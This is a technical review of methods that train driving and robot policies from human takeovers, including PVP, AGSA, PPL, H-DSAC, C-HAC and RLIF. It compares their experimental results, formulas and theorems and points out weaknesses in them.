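In the MetaDrive experiments, a trained neural network played the human. Each method received 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, which includes watching as well as driving:

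| Method | Steps driven by the expert | Total steps | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert network itself | – | – | 84% ± 5 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% ± 6 |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 62% ± 6 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% ± 7 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% ± 9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% ± 3 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% ± 4 |

AIM, Ensemble-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger all clone about the same number of expert steps, so the gap of more than 20 points is good evidence that AIM requests help at better moments. PVP's expert, however, spent most of its 2,000 steps watching, which left only 400 corrections to learn from. The comparison with PVP therefore shows that AIM makes better use of the expert's limited attention, but not that it learns more from each correction.

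Without the TD loss, AIM's success rate fell to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. AIM's advantage seems to depend on how this loss spreads the labels to other states. On a simple test road with cones and a roadblock, AIM requested help only near the obstacles after 2,000 steps. By 4,000 steps it requested none, while ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help at both obstacles.

Cai and colleagues did not test AIM with people. A network can take over instantly, but a person who has looked away needs time to understand the traffic before driving safely. AIM's only advance warning comes from what TD learning builds into the values, so its savings may be considerably smaller on a real road.

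Later rules for requesting help use other signals. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert policy takes control when predicted danger exceeds an adaptive threshold. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) requests help based on a general-purpose reward model's estimates of task progress. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a request policy on how much past interventions had helped. In live missions with human supervisors, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

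### A penalty before the takeover

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) describes AGSA, a method designed for supervisors who are tired, inexperienced or working over a slow connection. AGSA uses two learning agents, a gating agent that decides when the human should drive and another that does the driving.

The gating agent compares two values, Q_g(s, 1) for calling the human and Q_g(s, 0) for leaving the driving agent in control. After each takeover, the human judges whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of human driving was better than the previous one. A reward model r_ψ learns from the comparisons. If R is the model's total reward for a stretch of driving, the predicted probability that stretch σ is better than stretch σ′ is

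exp R(σ) / (exp R(σ) + exp R(σ′)).

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. The gating agent's reward combines the judgement of the request with a small multiple of the learned reward. Xue and colleagues reason that people find it easier to compare two stretches of driving than to drive well on demand.

The driving agent's reward is simpler. It gets −1 for its last action before a takeover and 0 for every other action. It does not train on the human's steps, so it can't learn bad driving from a clumsy rescue. The human only moves the car to a state from which the agent can continue.

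PVP, by contrast, labels the two actions in the takeover state itself. The earlier example of a car drifting to the right shows the difference. The human allows the drift in states 1 and 2 and takes over in state 3. The PVP values are those after the agent has learned the recovery, and the AGSA values assume that it still drifts:

| State | Action | PVP | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steer left (human) | 1 | Not used |
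| 3 | Continue straight (overridden) | −1 | Not used |
| 2 | Keep drifting | 0.99 | −1 |
| 1 | Begin to drift | 0.98 | 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99 |

AGSA penalises the drift, while PVP can reward it. The car executed the action in state 2, so TD learning can use this −1, unlike a −1 for an overridden action. The agent also has no incentive to provoke takeovers, because the human's driving never adds to its values.

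The highest value an AGSA agent can achieve is 0, and a parked car achieves it unless the gating agent calls the human to get it moving. HACO's agent stayed at its starting point when each takeover carried a constant penalty, and AGSA's proxy reward creates a similar incentive. The gating agent therefore has to learn from the human's judgements that standing still is also a problem.

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in MetaDrive with students who had little or no experience of the simulator. They added random control delays and sped up the simulation at times, to imitate remote driving. Every method in the table except behaviour cloning trained for 20,000 steps, and the results are averages over three runs:

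| Method | Steps involving the human | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test journey | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 5.78 | 40% ± 2 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 3.90 | 19% ± 2 |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 6.05 | 17% ± 1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | – | 2.17 | 7% ± 2 |
| Failure detection | 9,400 | 66 | 1.92 | 0% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 8.38 | 0% |

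RLIF, a 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, also gives a reward of −1 just before a takeover, but the human decides when to take over. Its success rate is almost the same as PVP's, so moving the penalty one step earlier made little difference by itself. AGSA's gain over RLIF more likely comes from its gating agent, ignoring the human's driving, or both. Failure detection, which learns to copy people's takeover decisions, failed completely here. AIM may have the same problem, because its request rule also relies on good human examples.

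AGSA's 40% success rate is the best in the table but still low, and its test journeys had a high safety cost. PVP's 17% is far below the 86% it reached in 2023 with practised supervisors and twice as many steps. Poor supervision probably caused much of that drop, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Participants rated how much concentration each method demanded on a scale from 1 to 5. AGSA scored 1.6, PVP 4.5 and RLIF 4.7. AGSA's low score is hard to reconcile with its listed settings. If each takeover lasted the specified four steps, 7,900 human steps would mean nearly 2,000 requests, each requiring two judgements. Sessions lasted no more than half an hour, so the takeovers in MetaDrive may have been longer or the judgements less frequent.

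In three simulated walking and running tasks, trained networks of varying skill replaced the human as teacher. AGSA learned well even from weak ones. On the two-legged walker task, a teacher at about 15% of the reference level produced an agent that scored 114, where 100 is roughly expert level. But the simulated judgements came from the environment's reward and from value functions trained on it. They gave the agent more precise information about the reward than a real supervisor could have, which is partly why it could surpass its teacher.

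### One correction, several states

A supervisor who takes over early keeps the car out of danger, but the agent then collects no data on the dangerous states it was heading for. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* fills this gap with a forecast, made every second, of where the car will be over the next ten steps if the agent repeats its current action. The system draws the predicted path on the screen, in red if it ends in a collision and in green if it is safe, and the human uses this display to decide whether to take over.

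During a takeover, PPL stores the human's action a_h and the agent's proposed action a_n. It assumes that the human would also prefer a_h to a_n in each of the next L forecast states. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, or 1 metre per step, and a broken-down vehicle is 9 metres ahead. The agent would hold its speed, but the human brakes. With L = 4, PPL stores five comparisons:

| State | Distance to the vehicle | Preferred action | Rejected action |
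|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 9 m | Brake | Hold speed |
| Forecast 1 | 8 m | Brake | Hold speed |
| Forecast 2 | 7 m | Brake | Hold speed |
| Forecast 3 | 6 m | Brake | Hold speed |
| Forecast 4 | 5 m | Brake | Hold speed |

The car never reaches the last four states at full speed, because the human has already braked. At 5 metres it may be too late to stop, but braking is still better than holding speed, so the comparison remains correct. PPL applies a correction to later states that the human prevented the car from reaching, whereas PVP spreads values to states the car visited before the takeover.

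PPL has no critic and trains the policy directly on the loss

−E[log σ(β · log π(a⁺|s) − β · log π(a⁻|s))] − E[log π(a_h|s)].

Here a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the rejected one, β is 0.1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The first part is a contrastive preference loss, which makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose braking is preferred to holding speed. If the policy makes holding speed ten times as likely as braking, the loss for that comparison is 0.81. It falls to 0.69 when the two are equally likely and to 0.58 when braking is ten times as likely. The second part is ordinary behaviour cloning on the states where the human actually drove.

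### How far ahead a correction applies

A long horizon covers more of the states the agent might reach, but the human's action may be wrong in the later ones. If a road bends left and then right, steering left is better than going straight at first, but may be worse a second later. The theorem behind PPL describes this trade-off. It limits how much less reward the agent π_n collects than the human π_h:

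J(π_h) − J(π_n) ≤ U/(1 − γ) · [√((ε + 4(βM + log 2) · δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist].

The quantities are:

- δ_dist: the mismatch between the states in the comparisons and those the agent visits when it drives alone;
- δ_pref: the mismatch between the stored pairs of actions and those the human and the agent would really choose in each state;
- ε: how much higher the agent's preference loss is than the human's;
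- U: the most that a single choice of action can change the human's Q value;
- M: the largest difference between the log-probabilities of two actions.

A longer horizon reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref, but δ_pref carries more weight in the bound. With β = 0.1, and leaving out ε and M, a δ_pref of 0.01 adds 0.37 to the bracket, while a δ_dist of 0.01 adds 0.02. The bound is uninformative once the bracket reaches 1, so it favours short horizons. But it can't be used to calculate the best horizon, because δ_dist and δ_pref both equal 1 when a finite set of examples is compared with continuous states and actions.

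In MetaDrive, success improved as the horizon L rose from 2 to 4 steps and declined at longer horizons. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. Four steps cover only 0.4 seconds of driving, and the best L may differ at other speeds or on other roads.

### Real people and trained networks

Five students with driving licences and video-game experience took part in the human experiments. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes with PPL. A second set of experiments replaced the people with a network trained for 20 million steps on a reward and a safety cost. In that set PPL stopped after 6,000 steps, while the other methods again used 10,000:

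| Method | Human steps | Success rate, real people | Network's steps | Success rate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher alone | – | 95% ± 4 | – | 83% ± 7 |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% ± 7 | 1,200 | 80% ± 4 |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% ± 8 | 2,500 | 56% ± 7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% ± 4 | 2,900 | 49% ± 7 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% ± 11 | 3,200 | 41% ± 8 |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% ± 10 | 2,700 | 33% ± 11 |
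| HACO | 6,300 | 11% ± 5 | 2,600 | 36% ± 15 |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% ± 1 | 3,900 | 11% ± 6 |

With real people, PPL succeeded 30 percentage points more often than PVP and needed about 40% fewer human steps. Part of this advantage could come from the display, if the supervisors of the other methods did not see the forecast. But PPL still led PVP by 24 points in the network experiments, where the network followed the same takeover rule with every method, based on the same forecast.

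Every method did better when taught by the network than by humans, although the network drove worse than the humans. PPL came within 3 points of the network but remained 19 points behind its human teachers. A network is probably more consistent and easier to copy, so AIM's 82% may also overstate how well it would do with human supervisors. AIM and PPL can't be ranked by comparing their papers either, because PVP scored 62% after 2,000 steps in AIM's experiments but 56% after 10,000 in PPL's, even though the expert networks were about equally good.

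The remaining tests of PPL's components used the network:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full PPL | 81% |
| Forecasts from a simple vehicle model | 78% |
| Behaviour cloning only, no preference loss | 42% |
| Copying the human's action in the forecast states | 36% |
| Preference loss only, no behaviour cloning | 4% |

Training the agent to copy a correction in the forecast states worked no better than ignoring those states. The forecasts became useful when the agent was trained to prefer the human's action to its own, perhaps because the human's action can be better than the agent's without being the right one to copy. The preference loss must be combined with cloning because it only ranks actions and doesn't keep the policy close to human driving.

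PPL's main results used MetaDrive itself to produce the forecasts, which no real car could do. The simple vehicle model is a more realistic option. It calculates the car's path from its speed and steering, and assumes that all other traffic stands still. Over one second, this assumption is often harmless, and using the model lowered the success rate by only 3 points. But if one car follows another at a distance of 15 metres, both travelling at 20 metres per second, the model predicts a crash where there is no danger. It can also miss a car that is about to cross the road.

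To test PPL with worse forecasts, Cai and colleagues added random noise to the predicted states. PPL still beat the other methods in MetaDrive when the noise was a quarter as large as the state. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out over many examples, the errors from treating traffic as stationary recur whenever another vehicle moves in the same way.

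## 2025: real vehicles and the return of the reward

HACO, PVP and the 2025 methods for reducing the supervisor's work had trained driving policies only in simulators. In 2025, two teams applied PVP's labels to real machines, which have noisy sensors and operate around people who follow no fixed rules. One of the teams also reintroduced a reward function, but only after the human had finished teaching.

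### Two robots in 15 minutes

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) introduced PVP4Real in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* and used it to train a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Both robots started with untrained networks. The policy chose a forward speed and a turning speed five times a second, and a person with a joystick could override it.

PVP4Real keeps PVP's critic, with its labels of +1 and −1, its reward-free TD loss and its equal sampling from two buffers. The change is in the policy's loss, which now has two parts:

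−E[Q(s, a_n)] − E[I(s) · log π(a_h | s)].

The first part comes from PVP and favours actions with high proxy values. The second is behaviour cloning on the steps the human drove, where I(s) = 1. In PVP, the human's actions influence the policy only through the critic, which may overrate an untried action early in training. The cloning term trains the policy directly to copy the human's actions on takeover steps, while the critic still shapes its behaviour everywhere else.

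In the navigation task, the wheeled robot drove along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and walking people. Its only input was the colour and depth images from the last five steps. In the person-following task, each robot had to stay about 4 metres from a person walking in an empty car park. Ready-made software found the person in the camera image, so the policy received only 25 numbers, which described a box around the person over five steps.

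Each policy trained for 2,000 steps, or just under 7 minutes of driving. With computing and hardware delays, a session took up to 15 minutes according to the paper, although Peng and colleagues give 20 minutes for navigation and 10 for following on their project page. The comparison policy cloned about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Robot | Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
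|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | Drive along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Wheeled | Pass a stationary obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Wheeled | Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Wheeled | Stop for a person who steps out, then continue | 60% | 100% |
| Wheeled | Follow a person straight ahead | 100% | 100% |
| Wheeled | Follow a left curve | 60% | 80% |
| Wheeled | Follow a right curve | 60% | 100% |
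| Wheeled | Follow, with a sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Legged | Follow a person straight ahead | 80% | 100% |
| Legged | Follow a left curve | 60% | 100% |
| Legged | Follow a right curve | 100% | 100% |
| Legged | Follow a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| Legged | Follow, with a sudden stop | 80% | 100% |

In the corridor, the cloned policy got stuck facing walls and made emergency stops where nothing was in the way. PVP4Real failed on 3 of the 20 stationary obstacles. If failures are independent, the robot would pass three obstacles in a row about 61% of the time (0.85³).

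The sharp turn is the most interesting case because nobody had demonstrated it in training. The person walked off at a right angle and could leave the camera's view. A competent human driver rarely loses sight of the person, so the cloned policy had almost no examples of images without the person. The PVP4Real policy, however, had lost sight of people during its own training, and the human had shown it how to recover.

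In most rows, the gap between the two methods is too large to be luck. A score of 100% is less certain than it looks, though, because a policy with a true success rate of 86% has a 5% chance of passing all 20 trials. The trials also seem to test only one trained policy for each robot and task, so they don't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

Behaviour cloning was the only baseline on the robots. Without a comparison to HG-DAgger or the original PVP, the experiment can't separate the effect of the proxy values from that of live corrections. Peng and colleagues did compare PVP4Real with PVP in MetaDrive, over eight runs with a trained network in place of the human. They report that PVP4Real needed less help from the network, but not that it drove better.

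### A distribution in place of a single value

A different group, at Tianjin University in China, used PVP's labels to train a car-like vehicle on campus roads (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *From Learning to Mastery*). Their method is called Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (H-DSAC). PVP's critic outputs one number for each action, while H-DSAC's outputs a mean Q and a standard deviation σ, which describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of values.

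The labels are the same as PVP's. The critic fits its Gaussian to a spike at the label, and the part of the loss that depends on the network is

- human's action: log σ + (1 − Q)² / (2σ²);
- overridden action: log σ + (−1 − Q)² / (2σ²).

The mean moves towards the label with a force of (1 − Q)/σ² for the human's action. If Q is 0.6, the force is 0.4 when σ is 1 and 1.6 when σ is 0.5, so an error counts for more when the critic is confident. For a fixed Q, the loss is smallest when σ equals the distance between Q and the label. (The paper prints the gradient for the overridden action with +1 as its target, a slip that the team corrected in its next paper.)

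When an inconsistent supervisor gives the same action both labels equally often, PVP's value for that action settles at 0, the same value as an action far from any label. H-DSAC's labelling loss leads to a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, so σ reflects the disagreement. But the H-DSAC policy maximises only the mean, plus an incentive for varied actions, so it does not use σ directly.

That incentive is the entropy term from soft actor-critic, which HACO had used and PVP had dropped. It weakens PVP's limits on the values, because TD learning adds a small entropy bonus at every step. If the bonus is 0.01 per step and γ is 0.99, an endless road without labels has a value of 0.99, almost as high as the label for a human action.

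H-DSAC's policy also draws its actions at random, which had badly harmed PVP when Peng and colleagues tried it in CARLA. It did no such damage here. The team trained each takeover method for 50,000 steps on 20 MetaDrive maps, with a steering wheel, and tested it on ten others:

| Method | Human steps | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test journey | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
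| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 32 ± 5 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 83% ± 5 |
| PVP | 15,700 | 34 ± 3 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 80% ± 3 |
| IWR | 37,100 | 49 | 4.00 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 56 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Behaviour cloning | 50,000 | – | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0% |

The 3-point difference between H-DSAC and PVP is smaller than the variation over three runs, so the distribution did not clearly raise the success rate. The halved safety cost is stronger evidence for H-DSAC, although the two methods also differ in their policies and underlying algorithms. The table also provides an outside check on PVP, whose 80% success rate is close to the 80.8% its inventors obtained with a steering wheel.

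### The campus trial

The Tianjin vehicle carried lidar, cameras and radar. Software detected the obstacles around it and converted them into 240 distances, the same format that MetaDrive uses, so the policy did not have to learn to interpret raw sensor data, as the delivery robot in the corridor did. The policy also received the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, the next 30 checkpoints and an instruction such as "turn left".

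Training took place on Route 1, with real pedestrians, bicycles and cars. The policy started from scratch and drove under supervision for 100,000 steps at 10 steps a second. The paper describes this as about two hours, but 100,000 steps at that rate take 2 hours and 47 minutes. The safety driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Li and colleagues describe the course of training as follows, with driving times calculated from the step counts:

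| Steps | Driving time | Driving and takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | First 17 minutes | Almost random driving, frequent takeovers |
| 10,000–40,000 | 17–67 minutes | Begins to drive straight but with an unsteady speed; fewer takeovers |
| About 50,000 | 83 minutes | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles enter the training; takeovers rise sharply |
| 60,000 | 100 minutes | Takeovers fall again |
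| 80,000 | 133 minutes | Completes Route 1 without a takeover |

The rise in takeovers at 50,000 steps makes the later fall stronger evidence that the policy improved. A supervisor who had simply become more tolerant would have had little reason to take over more often halfway through. At first the policy could not handle something in the traffic, but about 17 minutes of driving later it did better.

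In the test, the vehicle completed Route 1. In the paper's examples from that route, it kept its lane, turned left around a pedestrian, stopped for another who was crossing and took a sharp bend. The examples from Route 2, which the vehicle had not trained on, involve an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy junction.

These manoeuvres are only examples. The paper reports no success rate for either route, number of test drives, repeated training run or comparison with another method. It also doesn't report that the vehicle completed Route 2. The trial shows that a supervised vehicle can learn a campus route from takeovers in an afternoon, but how reliably it would drive the route again is unknown.

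### A reward after the human has finished

A policy that learns only from a person may copy that person's caution and, for example, wait behind a slow car that it could safely overtake. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore added a second stage of training, in which the agent practises alone and learns from MetaDrive's reward. They call the two-stage method C-HAC.

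The first stage is H-DSAC with a different name. The two papers share six authors and report identical scores for this stage, including a success rate of 83% ± 5 and a safety cost of 32.12 ± 4.68. These results therefore count as a single piece of evidence for the human-guided method.

During the first stage, a separate critic learns how much reward the human-guided policy collects, without influencing that policy. The second stage then works like this:

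1. Copy the human-guided policy, π_g, to create a second policy, π_r. From now on π_g stays fixed.
2. At each step, let both policies propose an action.
3. Use the reward critic to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each action's total reward.
4. Let π_r drive if its action is very likely to be better. Otherwise π_g drives.
5. Update the critic and π_r from the reward.

The probability in step 4 is

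P = 1 − Φ((Q_g − Q_r) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The reward-trained policy takes control if P exceeds 1 − δ. The team set δ to 0.15, so P has to exceed 0.85.

Suppose the critic estimates a total of 100 for the human-guided action and 106 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 4. The difference of 6 is 1.06 times √(16 + 16), so P is 0.86 and π_r drives. If both standard deviations are 5, the ratio falls to 0.85, P is 0.80 and π_g keeps control. The two policies are copies at the start of the stage, so P is about 0.5 and the human-guided policy does most of the driving.

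The formula treats the two estimates as independent, although they come from the same network in the same state. More seriously, π_r learns to choose whatever this critic rates highly, and the same critic's estimates then determine whether π_r may drive. If the critic overrates a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, π_r will propose it and the switch may allow it. Driving then exposes the error, which training from a fixed recording would not, but possibly through a crash.

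The paper also contains a theorem that is meant to limit how much worse the combined policy, π_b, can be than π_g:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_g) − (1 − β) · √2 · σ_max · Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ).

J is the expected total reward, β measures how much control stays with π_g, and σ_max is the largest standard deviation. Because Φ⁻¹(0.15) is −1.04, the formula implies an improvement that grows as the critic becomes less certain. With β = 0.5, σ_max = 4 and γ = 0.99, the implied gain is 293 points, whereas the whole second stage raised the average test reward in MetaDrive by 40.

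The proof wrongly uses an upper bound on the advantage of π_r, which holds where π_g drives, as a lower bound where π_r drives. If the critic gave the exact value of each action when π_g drives afterwards, switching to a better action could only help, but a learned critic doesn't guarantee this.

### What the second stage gained and cost

The second stage lasted 950,000 steps. The table compares C-HAC with its own first stage and with DSAC, the algorithm underneath it, which learned from the reward alone:

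| Policy | Total steps | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test journey | Test reward | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 50,000 | 32 ± 5 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 353 | 83% ± 5 |
| Both stages | 1,000,000 | 176 ± 32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 393 | 91% ± 2 |
| DSAC, reward only | 1,000,000 | 7,440 ± 3,590 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 349 | 77% ± 9 |
| Recorded human driving | 50,000 | 23 | 0.39 | 378 | 97% |

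The success rate rose by 8 points and the safety cost per test journey halved, a clear gain even with only three runs. C-HAC earned more reward than the human and had a lower safety cost, but it reached its destination less often. In one congested scene that the team shows, C-HAC accelerated and overtook, while the first-stage policy slowed down and waited, the sort of timidity that HACO's supervisors had also taught their agents.

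The second stage added about 140 crashes. This is a low rate per step, about one crash every 11 minutes, compared with one every two and a half minutes in the first stage and far more for DSAC. But the second stage lasts 26 hours at MetaDrive's usual rate with nobody supervising, and no one could let a real car practise like that on a public road. The second stage probably has to take place in a simulator, which would bring back the mismatch between simulation and reality that training on the campus had avoided.

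Two weaker versions of the method show why the switch matters. Performance fell by 70% when π_r took over completely at the start of the second stage, and by 50% when the switch compared only the means, which is the same as setting δ to 0.5. With the full method, it fell by 20% before improving. If these figures are for the combined policy, even the 20% loss contradicts the theorem as printed.

C-HAC and PVP use the reward differently, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. When Peng and colleagues added the reward to PVP from the start of training, its success rate in MetaDrive fell from 85.7% to 75.5%. That version trained one critic on both the human labels and the rewards, whose totals are far larger. C-HAC keeps them in separate critics, so neither distorts the other. C-HAC also trained for 25 times as many steps, and the PVP result seems to come from a single run.

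The 70% drop shows that waiting until the human has finished is not enough. The two experiments suggest that a reward can improve a competent policy if the human's values stay intact and the new policy must perform well before it gets control. Li and colleagues did not test using the reward from the start in their own set-up, so the importance of the order remains a guess. They also did not test another session with the human in place of the reward, so some of the gain may come from more practice.

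C-HAC uses MetaDrive's own reward, which penalizes crashes lightly. Starting from a competent policy would have allowed a heavier penalty, as Knox and colleagues had suggested. C-HAC's low safety cost suggests that the light penalty did little harm in MetaDrive, where the human-guided policy could still take back control.

None of this evidence comes from the road. The C-HAC paper reports a campus trial with the same two routes, 100,000 supervised steps and manoeuvres as the H-DSAC paper, again without success rates. It doesn't mention a reward or the switch between policies in that trial. The two papers most likely describe the same test, which provides no evidence about the second stage.

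### Takeovers from production cars

Researchers have continued to combine human guidance with reinforcement learning, for example in *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues). *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the largest test on takeovers from real roads, uses no live training. It used 11,162 recordings of takeovers in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai to improve the model already driving those vehicles.

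That model plans a path for the next six seconds, so the team trained a second network to score whole paths. It was trained to give higher scores to paths close to good human driving and lower scores to those that led to a takeover. The score is a learned reward, and the team tried two ways of using it. One adjusted the driving model directly to raise the scores of its paths. The other used the score only to choose a better path for the six seconds before each takeover, which the model then learned to copy if that path scored clearly higher than the recorded one.

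They tested the results in 587 scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model already in the vehicles | 70.9% |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.3% |
| Adjusting the model to raise its score | 77.3% |
| Copying better paths chosen by the score | 81.6% |

Raising the score directly beat plain copying by only 12 scenes, while choosing better examples beat it by 37. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model trained to raise its score may drift towards paths unlike those the scoring network learned from, where the network's scores are less reliable. C-HAC's critic could be unreliable for the same reason. Limiting which paths were replaced helped here too. When the team dropped the margin and the six-second limit, the method replaced 78% of the recorded paths before takeovers instead of 34%, and its success rate fell by 2 points.

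## Up to 2026: testing the assumptions about human takeovers

Proxy values depend on two assumptions about the supervisor. The first, about timing, is that people take over when the agent chooses a bad action, so that action deserves a low value. The second, about quality, is that people then drive well, so their corrections deserve high values. PVP builds both into its labels of −1 and +1. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that need only one of these assumptions and have measured how well real people satisfy them. Most of the evidence comes from robot arms, but some evidence about timing comes from recordings of drivers supervising production cars.

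### Learning from the takeover alone

In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) dropped the quality assumption, because a mistake is often easier to notice than to correct. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision is right about the danger, but an agent that copies this learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. RLIF uses the same reward as AGSA's driving agent: −1 for the last action before a takeover and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the recorded steps, which can include the human's, though these get no extra reward.

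Luo and colleagues prove a performance bound that separates a person's skill as a driver from their skill as a judge. The person corrects the agent with one policy and uses the Q values of another, possibly better, policy to decide when to take over. They usually do so when their own action would be better than the agent's by more than a tolerance δ. The bound says that the trained agent falls short of the best possible policy by no more than the better of these two policies does, plus

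δε/(1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the two policies. For DAgger, the bound depends on the correcting policy alone. A poor driver who is a good judge can therefore train a good agent. If δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 5 points, on a scale where the highest possible total is 100. The bound applies only once the agent has found the best way to avoid takeovers.

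In the main experiments, trained networks of varying skill replaced the human. The scores below are success rates for the pen task and percentages of a reference score for the other two:

| Task | Skill of the correcting network | RLIF, takeovers based on Q values | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
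| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF did far better than its weakest teachers, but at least in the walking task, a near-optimal judge chose when the teacher took over. With the 20% teacher, the walking score fell from 103 to 67 when the judge's Q values came from data at the 60% level, and to 34 at the 10% level. RLIF therefore depends less on the quality of corrections and more on their timing. A real operator's timing was good enough in two robot-arm tasks. In about 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. It also unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 trials.

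Even well-timed takeovers may not fully describe a task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained an agent with RLIF on a lunar-landing game in which a simulated supervisor stepped in only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The agent learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground. Every policy that causes no takeovers has a total reward of 0, so the reward does not favour landing over hovering.

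Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalizes the agent for departing from its starting policy, and with it the agent learned to land. RIFT also handled takeovers that came a fixed number of steps late, a delay that made RLIF worse. But it needs a starting policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid takeovers, RIFT's success rate stayed just below 50%. HACO and PVP start from untrained networks, so they depend on the human's driving to show the agent where to go.

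### When people step in, and how well they correct

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions on real people. Eight participants with experience operating robots remotely supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. For each task, the team also trained a reference policy with a sparse reward, which the robot receives only for completing the task. The team used the reference values, Q\* for actions and V\* for states, to judge both the robot and the humans.

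The robot's actions had almost the same value relative to the best available action at takeovers as at other times, so a single bad action does not seem to have prompted each takeover. Recent progress, V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), the change in value over the last k steps, did differ. Every participant stepped in after the value had levelled off or fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the participants were instructed to do this, the result partly reflects those instructions.

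To judge the corrections, the team estimated how many steps the task would still take after the human's action and divided this by the number after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations, where 1 is optimal. In 30.1% of takeovers, the human left the robot further from completing the task than before. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. If these estimates are right, PVP's labels would have ranked the two actions wrongly in 30% to 48% of these corrections.

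The estimates contain some error, though. By the same measure, 17% of takeovers made progress at least as fast as an optimal policy, which should be impossible to beat. The ratio also exaggerates small slips near the end of a task. If one step remains and a slip adds two more, the ratio is 3.

The human corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. The final policies chose actions with higher values than the humans' actions in the same states, although both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. PVP would give the human's strategy +1 and the robot's −1 even if both worked.

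People probably give better corrections when driving than when controlling the robot arm with a 3D mouse. The people who recorded driving for the PVP experiments almost always reached their destination, and most adults have more practice with a steering wheel than with a 3D mouse.

### A model of takeovers based on progress

The team turned their finding about timing into a model that can replace people in simulations. The probability of a takeover is

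- α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ;
- β otherwise.

Here δ is a threshold for progress. The best fit to the human data had k = 9, δ = −0.158 and α = 0.599. Because δ is negative, the higher probability applies only after the value falls, not when it just stops rising. The fitted model therefore describes setbacks better than a lack of progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 is equivalent to losing about 22 steps of progress.

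On data it had not seen, the model based on progress detected 61% of takeovers, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on the robot's latest action detected 45%, with 11% of its predictions correct, and random guessing scored about 8% on both measures. Progress is the better predictor, but it leaves much of the timing of people's takeovers unexplained.

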